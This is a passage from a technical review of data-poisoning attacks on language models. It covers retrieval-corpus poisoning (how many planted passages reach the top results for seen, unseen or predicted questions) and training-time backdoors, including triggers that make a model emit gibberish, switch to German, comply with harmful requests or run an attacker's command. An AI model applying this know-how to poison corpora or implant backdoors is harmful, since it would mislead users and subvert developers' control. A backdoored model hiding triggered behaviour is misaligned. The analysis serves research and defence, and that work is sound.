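$$\|\bar q\| = \sqrt{c+\frac{1-c}{M}}$$

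This follows from squaring the average, which gives *M* terms equal to 1 and *M*(*M* − 1) terms equal to *c*, all divided by *M*². The table shows the best cosine one passage can have with all the questions at once.

| Questions per passage | Questions at right angles (*c* = 0) | Unrelated questions in a typical encoder (*c* = 0.30) | Questions on one topic (*c* = 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
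| 5 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

The values of *c* are invented, though 0.30 matches the average similarity in the earlier normal-curve example. In that example, the entry threshold was 0.65 for a million passages, 0.69 for ten million and 0.76 for a billion, so one passage could serve at most five, three and two unrelated questions respectively. The number of shared passages an attack needs therefore does depend on corpus size, because a shared passage clears the threshold by less than one written for a single question.

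When the questions are all on one topic, the limit is 0.84 even with 100 of them, which is above all three thresholds. But the real thresholds for such questions may be higher if the corpus covers the topic well, and a readable text that carries a message will fall short of the limit.

None of this holds for a retriever that uses the dot product without normalising the vectors. Doubling the length of a passage's vector doubles its score on every question, so a long enough vector can exceed the threshold for any question with which it has a positive cosine. How long a vector can get depends on the encoder. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that retrievers using the dot product were generally easier to attack. With one of these, Contriever, a single passage reached the top ten for every unseen question on a topic.

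They also found that E5, a cosine retriever that gives even random pairs of texts a high similarity, was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM, which spreads texts more evenly. This may be because a higher *c* raises the limit in the formula, although it may also raise the clean scores. The researchers present the link as a correlation.

A passage retrieved for many questions doesn't necessarily give a false answer to each of them. If a passage gives 1902 for the Marrow Bay light, adding a wrong date for a treaty and a wrong dose for a drug makes it less relevant to each question. Attacks on many questions therefore usually use the same message for all of them, such as a link or a refusal to answer.

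### Attacks on unseen and unrelated questions

In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), Zhong, Huang and colleagues prepared a small set of passages using the training questions from Natural Questions, then tested them on unseen questions from the same collection. The table shows the share of test questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20.

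| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, trained further on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With 500 passages, the attack reached at least half of the questions on every retriever in the table. On BM25, 50 passages reached none.

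The first row made the attack look more general than it was. All five retrievers use the dot product, but a single passage got through for most questions only with the original Contriever. Wang and colleagues later ran the same type of attack on another retriever, GTR, using 50 passages, and it reached the top 20 for only 9.6% of unseen Natural Questions items. Two methods that didn't need the retriever's parameters reached it for 4.3% and 5.2%.

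The passages in the table also contained no specific message. When Zhong and colleagues made them include a fixed false claim, the figures for Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten.

In *UniC-RAG*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker an easier task. The attacker knew all 500 target questions, which covered many subjects, but could plant only 100 texts, one for every five questions. The researchers compared grouping similar questions under one text with grouping them at random. They also ran PoisonedRAG with 100 texts written for 100 of the 500 questions. The percentages are top-five hit rates over all 500 questions.

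| Corpus | Passages | Similar questions grouped | Random groups | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3.7 million | 94.2% | 72.2% | 16.4% |
| HotpotQA | 5.6 million | 99.6% | 98.6% | 69.2% |
| MS MARCO | 10.0 million | 84.4% | 61.2% | 16.2% |
| Wikipedia | 47.8 million | 87.6% | 62.6% | 16.8% |

If each PoisonedRAG text worked only for its own question, the attack could reach at most 20%, and it came close to that on three of the corpora. On HotpotQA, the retriever must often have returned the texts for questions they weren't written for.

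The Wikipedia targets also came from Natural Questions, so the first and last rows allow a rough comparison by size. The larger corpus is about 13 times the size of the smaller one, and its hit rate with similar questions grouped is 6.6 points lower. That decline with size is close to the one Qian found for passages written for a single question.

Sharing works here, even for random groups, but these tests used Contriever with the dot product, the exception to the geometric limit. On HotpotQA, the hit rate fell from 99.6% to 61.4% and 64.2% with two versions of DPR. Larger groups were also harder to cover. When Geng and colleagues planted only the two texts written for two groups totaling 54 questions, the retriever returned one of those texts for 29 of the questions. Sharing reduces the number of texts needed per question, but the attacker still needs more texts to cover more questions equally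 well.

### When the attacker knows the topic but not the wording

Ben-Tov and Sharif measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters, using nine retrievers and the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO.

| What the attacker knows | Passages planted | Questions with a planted passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question | 1 | 100% on all nine retrievers |
| The topic, with sample questions | 10 | More than 50% on six of the nine |
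| Only a sample of questions on every subject | 100 | 5–20% on most |

In the second row, the attacker had half of the questions on a topic such as Harry Potter, and the researchers tested the attack on the other half. The attack in the last row reached 0% with one passage instead of 100. Knowing the topic therefore helps the attacker much more than extra passages do, as the geometry predicts.

The same ten Potter passages also worked in a different corpus. The researchers added them to a chat application that held the text of the seven books, then asked 20 new questions about how the books portray Harry. A planted passage reached the top three for 65% of the questions, and 35% of the answers turned negative about him. Without fitting, the same message reached the top three for 5% of the questions. In the phone experiment, fitting ten advertisements to phone-buying questions in general raised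 the share of unseen questions they reached from zero to 76%.

A narrow collection can make the topic obvious. Wang and colleagues tested an attack that used one passage and had access to the retriever's parameters. The passage reached the top 20 for 58.8% of unseen questions on NFCorpus, which is entirely medical, but for only 1.3% on Natural Questions. NFCorpus is also several hundred times smaller, so its narrow subject may not explain the whole gap.

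Not knowing the exact wording of the question hurts the attacker less than not knowing the question at all. Rewording the question lowered the success of Zou and colleagues' attack by 6 to 12 points. In Chang and colleagues' tests, retrieval fell by less than 10 points on most collections, and didn't fall once the attacker prepared for several wordings. For Geng and colleagues' shared texts, the top-five hit rate barely changed on HotpotQA and Wikipedia. It fell from 94% to 90% on Natural Questions and from 84% to 69% on MS MARCO, so the wording still matters a good deal for some questions.

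Agents that write their own searches can depart further from the user's words. Chang and colleagues planted one email in a mailbox that an agent could search. In one of four single-agent tasks, the retriever returned an email that simply repeated the user's question only 56% of the time, because the agent had reworded the question. In the other three, the retriever still returned it every time. More carefully tailored emails reached the top five in at least 98% of runs in all four tasks.

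### Can an attacker predict the question?

*Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* (2026) disputes the usual assumption that the attacker knows the question. It argues that attacking a specific question requires unrealistic access, because the attacker would have to watch a conversation as it happens, write a passage and insert it before the system answers. An operator could stop this by freezing the corpus or delaying new documents. The paper proposes an attack, called DirtyRAG, that doesn't require knowing the question.

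Many questions are predictable, so an attacker can plant a passage months before the user asks, while the operator is still adding to the corpus. The attacker doesn't need to predict the exact words, because the attack usually works almost as well when the question is reworded. The objection does hold for an attacker who learns the question only when the user types it.

Chen, He and colleagues (2025) share the concern about access in *MIRAGE*. Of the 12 earlier attacks they compare, six need the exact question, five need questions on the topic, and one needs to read the corpus. In their own attack, the attacker plants one document, prepared using simulated questions instead of real ones. They describe this attacker as knowing nothing about what users will ask, but the attacker chooses a fact to falsify in a real document, and that choice determines the subject of the questions.

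It is less certain how well attackers could predict real questions. Chang and colleagues used ten frequently asked questions for their email tests, but a language model generated the questions from the mailbox's history, which an outside attacker couldn't read. None of these studies had people guess what users would ask a system and then compared the guesses with its logs.

The easiest questions to predict, such as when the *Titanic* sank, are often harder to poison because many documents answer them. An attacker who targets an obscure question, such as the one about the Marrow Bay light, might wait years for anyone to ask it. The worst case for the operator is a predictable question that few documents answer, such as how to claim travel expenses at a particular company. Employees may ask it every week, and perhaps only one document in the corpus gives the answer.

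## Why a near-constant number of documents can poison a model in training

An attacker who can't predict what users will ask can try to poison the language model instead of its corpus. Developers train models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish a page that a developer might collect. The attacker usually wants to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when a certain phrase, the trigger, is present. The attacker chooses the trigger and the behaviour, and the poisoned documents show the two together. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

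Researchers used to assume that this attacker needs a fixed share of the training data. Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024), who are not the group behind the retrieval benchmark, poisoned 0.1% of the text used for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. A fixed share means more documents as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text. A common rule is 20 training tokens for each parameter (a number that training adjusts). Under that rule, a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion. If a poisoned document averages 1,680 tokens, 0.1% is about 7,100 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger.

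Zhang's group trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so their experiments didn't test whether poisoning a larger training set takes more poisoned documents.

### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran that test. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. The eight combinations of model size and data amount, three poison counts and three random seeds make 72 models.

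| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of the tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12 or 24 billion | 0.0070%, 0.0035% or 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20, 40 or 80 billion | 0.0021%, 0.0011% or 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and it is very high for gibberish. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly degraded.

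With 250 poisoned documents, the rise at the end of training exceeded 200 for every model size and amount of data, even though the poison rate falls 43-fold from the first row of the table to the last. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

The experiment used only three poison counts, so the number needed lies somewhere between 100 and 250 and could differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5. It would have risen 43-fold if it grew in proportion to the data, and 6.6-fold if it grew with the square root. The results rule out both. They are consistent with growth at about the fourth root, though the training curves suggest even that is too fast. When Souly and colleagues plotted success against the number of poisoned documents seen so far, the curves for different model sizes lay close together, and with 500 documents their ranges overlapped.

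The larger models also had more training data. If extra clean text weakens a backdoor and extra parameters strengthen it, the two effects could cancel out and keep the number of poisoned documents needed constant. The runs with half and double the data separate the two effects, but only over a fourfold range of data and only for the two smaller model sizes.

### Switching language, and fine-tuning

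In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout training, and resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from the halfway point. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor worked about equally often at different poisoning rates once the model had been trained on the same number of poisoned examples.

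The researchers also poisoned snapshots of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through its training, from halfway and from just before the end. The last had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first. When the learning rate (the size of each training step) was the same, all three learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches. A batch is the group of examples the model processes before each parameter update.

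Souly and colleagues could vary the dataset size more widely in fine-tuning, the shorter stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack that made the model switch to German passed 80% success at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples with either dataset size.

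"Near-constant" turns out to be the right description here. The researchers searched for a simple formula that fits the Llama results, with *m* poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*, and found

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{m}}$$

Solving for *m* gives

$$m = \frac{\ln\ln n \;-\; \ln\ln(0.86/\text{success rate})}{\ln(1/0.86)}$$

The number of poisoned examples grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*, which is extremely slow. For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 20 in a dataset of 100,000. At a billion examples it would give 24, but nobody should trust it that far. Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas would fit the same data and that they could behave differently outside the tested range. (The formula they fitted to the Pythia runs doesn't contain *n* at all.)

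The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training set-up. Lowering GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90, a far larger change than multiplying the data by a hundred produced. It also depends on the behaviour being taught. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the count of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, decided whether a backdoor took hold in fine-tuning, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. No run in that study succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

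### Why unrelated text may not dilute the trigger

Suppose a model were just a table that lists, for every phrase, what came next in the training data and how often. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, every entry under it comes from the poisoned documents. Adding a billion clean documents would add entries only under other phrases. The poisoned documents would become a smaller share of the training set but would still make up 100% of the documents containing the trigger.

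All of a neural network's behaviours share the same parameters, so training on a clean document can change how the model responds to the trigger, but the change need not weaken the backdoor. A document about tax law, for example, doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so it gives the model no evidence that gibberish is the wrong continuation. Most clean updates may therefore have almost no effect on the response to the trigger, and their small effects may partly cancel out. This is a conjecture, since none of the experiments measured these effects.

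It does fit the way Souly and colleagues built their fine-tuning data. For every poisoned example, they added one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. These examples teach the model to show the behaviour only when the trigger is present. The hundredfold growth in the data came from harmless instructions on other subjects, not from these refusals.

Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor, though. When Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia and then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor's success rate slowly declined. The decline differed between runs with different mixtures of poison, even though all of them had started near 100%. In fine-tuning, when all the poison came first, the success rate dropped to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples.

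A rough model shows what such forgetting would mean for the count. Suppose each poisoned document strengthens the association by *a*, and each clean document removes a small fraction δ of whatever strength is there. With *m* poisoned documents spread evenly among *n* clean ones, the strength at the end of training is about

$$a\,m \cdot \frac{1-e^{-\delta n}}{\delta n}$$

When δ*n* is small, this is close to *am*, and only the count matters. When δ*n* is large, it is close to (*a*/δ)(*m*/*n*), so the rate matters. The table shows how many poisoned documents the attacker needs, compared with the number needed for a model that forgets nothing.

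| δ*n* | Poisoned documents needed, relative to no forgetting |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 times |
| 1 | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 10 times |
| 100 | 100 times |

So the same process may require a constant number of poisoned documents when the training run is short relative to how quickly the model forgets, and a constant fraction when it is long. If all of Souly and colleagues' models learned and forgot at the same speed, their results would limit δ*n* to about 2.3 for the largest run. A run ten times as long could then need up to nine times as many poisoned documents. This is a worst case, because the Pythia backdoor faded roughly with the logarithm of further training. That is slower than assumed here, so the number needed would stay nearly constant for longer.

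Relevant training removes a backdoor much faster than unrelated text does. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 Turbo models with the German backdoor and trained them on German questions answered in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The same kind of training cut the rate to almost zero in a poisoned Pythia model. The examples taught the model not to answer in German, even though they didn't contain the trigger. Developers do a lot of safety training after pretraining, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors in their 72 models would survive a realistic version of it.

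One result suggests that the amount of clean text can matter. When all the poisoned examples came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack needed more of them after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. Twenty poisoned examples were enough at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the clean fine-tuning had shifted the parameters to a point where the backdoor was harder to learn.

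### Larger models and separate updates

Souly and colleagues propose that model size helps keep the number of poisoned documents needed nearly constant. Earlier research found that larger models learn from fewer examples, and one such study found them easier to poison. Souly and colleagues reason that if clean data dampens a backdoor even slightly, larger models must be compensating for it, since 250 documents still worked on them despite the additional clean data. That conclusion follows if clean data does dampen the backdoor, but this is uncertain. The 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor from 250 documents whether it trained on 6 billion or 24 billion tokens, so additional clean data had little dampening effect over that range.

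*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that attack success rose with model size. But all the models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the comparison can't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data.

The other proposal, from Souly and colleagues, is that the model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. This would explain why, in the Pythia experiments, runs with more poisoned examples per batch needed more of them in total. Ten poisoned examples in one batch produce a single update, computed from their average, whereas ten in separate batches produce ten updates, each starting from the result of the last.

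This would explain why the number of poisoned documents is such a good predictor when poison is rare. A few hundred poisoned documents scattered through billions of tokens will mostly land in different batches, so each one adds roughly one poisoned update. Extra clean text adds batches without poison but doesn't change the number of poisoned updates.

The number of updates can't be the whole explanation, because four fully poisoned batches of 1,024 examples each were enough to implant the German backdoor. The strength of an update evidently matters too. Souly and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis that needs more work, and note that real attacks are unlikely to put many poisoned documents in one batch.

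### A theory that predicts a rate

Seddik and Seddik (2026) give a mathematical explanation in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, using a two-class classifier small enough to solve exactly. The attacker takes a fraction π of the points in one class, shifts them by a distance α in a fixed direction (the trigger) and gives them the wrong label. Seddik and Seddik ask how large α must be for the attack to work at a given π.

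If the model can only draw a straight boundary, the attack's success depends on π and α through the product πα². If the model can also learn a curved feature that responds to the trigger, it depends on πα⁴. The trigger strength needed for a fixed success rate is therefore

$$\alpha_{\text{linear}} \propto \pi^{-1/2} \qquad\qquad \alpha_{\text{feature}} \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

When the poison fraction falls a hundredfold, poisoning the linear model takes a trigger ten times as strong, and poisoning the feature-learning model takes one about 3.2 times as strong. Learning features makes the model easier to poison, and the difference between the two models grows as the poison gets rarer. Experiments on simulated data and three sets of images, with poison fractions between 1% and 36%, matched both exponents.

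Seddik and Seddik call this the theoretical counterpart of the near-constant count, but that overstates their result. In their model, if the trigger's strength stays the same, success depends only on π, the poisoned share of the data. An attacker facing ten times as much data therefore needs ten times as many poisoned examples, as under the old assumption of a fixed share. Their analysis leaves out the number of examples because it assumes unlimited data and training to the exact optimum. They leave training on finite data to future work.

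Their formulas may be more useful for the question of unrelated text. In this model, clean points also vary along the direction of the trigger, and that variation is what resists the attack. Write σ for the standard deviation of the clean data in that direction. For a trigger in one of the data's principal directions, the conditions become

$$\pi_{\text{linear}} \propto (\sigma/\alpha)^2 \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{feature}} \propto (\sigma/\alpha)^4$$

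Halving σ cuts the required poison fraction to a quarter for the linear model and to a sixteenth for the feature-learning one, and the fraction goes to zero as σ does. (Seddik and Seddik write that a direction with *more* variation makes the attack easier, but their definition of trigger strength implies the opposite.) A phrase that never occurs in clean text resembles a direction with almost no clean variation, so at that extreme the model gives the same result as the lookup table. This comparison between phrases in documents and points in space is only an analogy.

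### Protein models and the timing of the poison

In addition to their retrieval test, Koilakos and colleagues poisoned models during training. They trained two kinds of 300-million-parameter protein model on amino acid sequences. The poisoning was meant to teach the models to follow a short trigger sequence, absent from the clean data, with a fixed continuation.

One schedule kept poison at 1% of the data throughout. The other added it at an increasing rate until it made up 0.1% of the total. The table shows the range in which the backdoor began to work most of the time, and the share of training completed by then, calculated from the two schedules.

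| Schedule | Poisoned examples seen | Share of training completed | Poison as a share of the data seen so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 5,000 to 12,500 | 4 to 11% | 1% |
| Late-weighted | 200 to 1,000 | 13 to 29% | 0.01 to 0.03% |

The late-weighted schedule needed fewer poisoned examples at a far lower rate, so the rate can't have determined success. But the number needed also differed by a factor of more than ten between schedules. Koilakos and colleagues think one reason is that the models had already trained for longer when most of the poison arrived. A model that has barely begun to learn what proteins look like may learn little from its first few thousand poisoned examples. The hypothesis about separate updates would also fit, because with large batches, a constant 1% rate puts several poisoned examples into the same update.

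These experiments don't test whether the count depends on the size of the dataset. Every run used 12 billion tokens, and the even schedule planted examples at a fixed rate, so the count rose in proportion to the amount of clean data. A proper test would plant the same number of examples in training runs of different lengths.

The range of 5,000 to 12,500 is also far above the 250 documents that worked for language models, but the two figures measure different things. The protein range marks when the backdoor first appeared in a run that went on to include 117,629 poisoned examples. The backdoor counted as successful only if the model reproduced at least 90% of the exact continuation, whereas the language models had to produce gibberish, which has no exact wording to match.

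### Damage that does follow the rate

Poison can also make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this by training pairs of language models that differed only in whether their data contained poison, and comparing their perplexity on clean text. They didn't look for a backdoor. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, followed a power law in the poison rate ε:

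$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here the rate is the natural measure, because the model's performance on clean text depends on the same parameters that all the clean documents are pulling into place. A simple case shows the tug of war. Let θ be one parameter whose best value on clean data is zero, let the clean loss be *h*θ²/2, and let the poison pull with a constant force *g*. Training then minimises

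$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{h\theta^2}{2} + \varepsilon g\theta$$

For small ε, the minimum is near θ = −ε*g*/*h*, where the clean loss is higher by ε²*g*²/(2*h*). Adding clean data lowers ε and moves this minimum back towards zero. Halving ε cuts the increase in clean loss to a quarter.

Halder and colleagues prove that smooth losses of this kind generally give an exponent of exactly 2, but the fitted exponent for their language models was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length. They show that fractional exponents can arise when rare, extreme examples contain much of what there is to learn, and suggest that stopping training after a finite time has a similar effect. They describe the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

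The power law doesn't conflict with the near-constant count, since a model can learn a response to one rare phrase while its average performance barely changes. When Souly and colleagues tested a poisoned Pythia model on eight standard benchmarks, its accuracy was within one percentage point of the clean model's on all of them. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than studies of backdoors do, because they wanted damage big enough to measure.

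A growing training set is a real obstacle to an attacker who wants to degrade a model in general, but it seems to be a much smaller obstacle to one who wants a single triggered behaviour.

### Beyond 13 billion parameters

No one seems to have publicly replicated the pretraining result on models with more than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 Turbo as a large model, so the fine-tuning results may hold above that size, but fine-tuning on at most 100,000 examples is a poor guide to pretraining on trillions of tokens. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the largest model in the study was much smaller than today's leading ones. Many of those also have a different design, called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token.

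According to the same analysis, the 250 documents taught a model to produce gibberish, which doesn't prove that 250 could teach a complex policy such as passing on private data. Anthropic, one of the institutions behind the study, likewise limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. Producing random text is about as easy a behaviour as a model could learn, so 250 may be near the low end of the number of documents an attack needs. A harder behaviour could need many more documents but the same number at every scale, or the number could rise with the size of the training set.

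## How the two constant costs differ

An attacker needs about as many poisoned passages in a large corpus as in a small one, and about as many poisoned documents in a large training set as in a small one. These two findings have different causes, but they are easy to read as one. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a review of security threats by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), lists the 250 documents from pretraining and PoisonedRAG's five passages per question in the same paragraph, without separating their causes.

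| | Poisoning a retrieved answer | Poisoning a model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Why the count barely grows | The retriever selects *k* passages and ignores the rest | Updates from all documents add up, but unrelated ones seem to affect the trigger very little |
| Standing of the result | Follows from the rank condition once its premises hold | Measured over a limited range, with no accepted derivation |
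| Unit of cost | A few passages per question | Per triggered behaviour, tens of examples or more in fine-tuning and hundreds of documents or more in pretraining |
| What activates it | A user's ordinary question | A trigger in the model's input |
| How long it lasts | Until someone removes the passage from the index | Until the developer retrains the model or the behaviour fades |
| Clean data that weakens it | Passages that compete for the same question | Examples that contradict the behaviour, and probably normal uses of the trigger |

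### Selection and accumulation

A retriever discards all but *k* passages before the language model reads anything. Training has no such step. The parameters after *T* batches are

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\, g_t$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the starting parameters, $g_t$ for the gradient computed from batch *t*, and $\eta_t$ for the step size. Every document enters this sum, including the ones about tax law. The number of poisoned documents needed can stay nearly constant only if the clean ones have little combined effect on the response to the trigger, or if larger models make up for it.

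A rough calculation shows that the average clean document must undo less than about a millionth of what one poisoned document does, if Souly and colleagues' largest and smallest models learn equally well from each poisoned document. They trained the largest on 260 billion tokens, equivalent to about 155 million documents of the same average length as the poisoned ones. If each clean document undid a millionth of a poisoned document's effect, the clean text would cancel 155 of the 250 poisoned documents and leave the equivalent of 95. The smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, would have kept the equivalent of 93 out of 100, and 100 were too few. In a corpus, a passage below the entry threshold undoes none of a poisoned passage's effect.

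### What each result rests on

An operator can test the retrieval result directly by adding a test passage to a copy of the corpus and running the search. If the corpus later grows a hundredfold, the operator can repeat the test.

To find out whether 250 documents would still work in a training set a hundred times larger, researchers need an expensive training run or a theory they trust. Seddik and Seddik's theory predicts that an attack needs a constant fraction of the data, not a constant number of documents. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), which analyses a simple model trained with squared error, also uses the poison fraction as its variable. In that model, a larger fraction can strengthen the response to a weak trigger but weaken the response to a strong one.

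### What the attacker gets

An attacker who can plant 250 texts could target 50 questions in a corpus, at five passages each, or perhaps insert one simple backdoor through a pretraining set. The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs also depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. In fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues often needed fewer than 100, but Pallakonda and colleagues had no success with fewer than 750, even though 750 examples made up as much as 49% of the data.

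Hu and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of a four-billion-parameter agent to make the agent run an attacker's command. With 2,500 poisoned documents in that data, the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of the test prompts. That figure comes from a single training run.

A backdoor usually needs someone to put the trigger in the model's input, whereas a retrieval attack needs only the user's question. But Hu and colleagues also tested a trigger that can appear in ordinary use, a file path containing a particular company's name. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, or about 500,000 documents. The path trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% for a rare string planted in the input.

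Poison is much simpler to remove from a retrieval corpus than from a trained model. When Dahal and Xiong deleted the planted passages, nearly all the changed answers reverted. Replacing the language model would not remove the poison, because the new model would receive the same passages. A backdoor is in the model's parameters, so deleting the poisoned documents from the dataset has no effect on a finished model or its copies, which all have the backdoor.

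Later training sometimes removes a backdoor, but Hu and colleagues' path trigger still worked on 92.7% of prompts after the last stage of post-training, compared with 92.0% after the first. That may be because their post-training covered instructions, safety and tool use in general, whereas the training that nearly removed Souly and colleagues' German backdoor trained the model directly against the German answers.

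### A tenfold increase in each

The table shows the effect of making a corpus and a fine-tuning set ten times larger without changing the poison. The retrieval figures come from Qian, who used one poisoned passage per question and GPT-4 as the judge. The training figures come from the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama runs.

| | Corpus: 1 million passages | Corpus: 10 million | Training set: 10,000 examples | Training set: 100,000 |
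|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison count | 1 per question | 1 per question | 20 | 20 |
| Poison rate | 0.0001% | 0.00001% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Attack success | 53% | 46% | 55% | 49% |

In both cases the rate falls by 90%, but success falls by only 6 or 7 percentage points. In training, according to the formula, one or two more poisoned examples would make up the difference, and with 40 examples success would be about 84% at either size. In the corpus, a second passage helps only if it scores high enough to be retrieved when the first doesn't, or changes the model's answer when the first doesn't.

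The outcome also depends on what the added text is about. If all nine million new passages covered tax law, the attack on the lighthouse question would almost certainly work as well as before. But if the attacker has planted five passages and the new text raises the number of equally well-matched correct passages from 5 to 50, the average poisoned share of the top five would fall from 50% to 9%.

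### Which clean examples weaken a backdoor

If a model worked like a lookup table, only clean text containing the trigger would weaken a backdoor. With *m* poisoned and *c* clean documents containing the trigger, the model would produce the attacker's continuation with probability *m*/(*m* + *c*), the same fraction as for well-matched passages in retrieval. A backdoor triggered by a common phrase would then require more poisoned documents in a larger dataset, because *c* would grow too.

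The experiments that found a near-constant number of documents used triggers that clean text almost never contains. Hu and colleagues' path trigger is closer to ordinary text, but they tested it only at the 0.1% rate, so they don't show how many documents it needs.

Clean examples that lack the trigger can even strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 5,000 lists of numbers. The same model had written them under an instruction to answer in German, for prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. (A model can sometimes pick up a trait from unrelated text written by another model with the same starting parameters, which researchers call subliminal learning.)

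The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. The new fine-tuned model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect, and neither did replacing the clean lists with general instructions.

Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the number task with the name Michael, so the model can't tell which of the two goes with German. Training favours the task, which is the larger feature. The clean lists show the task without German and leave the name as the better predictor. A regression model gives the share of the trait that the model shows when it sees the name:

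$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{b}{n_p} + \dfrac{b}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data from the same task. The constants *a* and *b* measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *b* = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 3% without clean data. It rises to 37% with 1,000 clean examples from the same task and 69% with 10,000, and it can't exceed 77% however many are added. Adding unrelated clean data leaves it at 3%.

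The upper limit, $1/(1 + b/n_p)$, depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share, so the model comes closer to deriving a constant count than the theories based on a fraction. But Clarke and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis, and it ignores batches. In their experiments, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again once the average batch held less than one poisoned example. A few hundred documents scattered through a pretraining set probably average far less than one per batch. The study covers two small language models, almost always fine-tuned through a small set of added parameters, and an image classifier, so it doesn't show that clean text would strengthen a backdoor in pretraining.

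In retrieval with fixed scores, by contrast, an added clean passage can never help a poisoned one get in.

### When the poison rate is the right measure

The number of poisoned texts predicts success much better than their share of the data when the target is one retrieved answer with little local competition, or one behaviour tied to a rare trigger. Clarke and colleagues found that the same poisoned fraction could make a model give many German answers when the training set was large and none when it was small.

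Halder and colleagues found that damage to general quality follows a power law in the poisoning rate, so the rate is a better measure of that damage than the poison count. If a dataset grows tenfold and the count stays fixed, the damage falls by a factor of 10 when the exponent is 1 and by a factor of 100 when it is 2.

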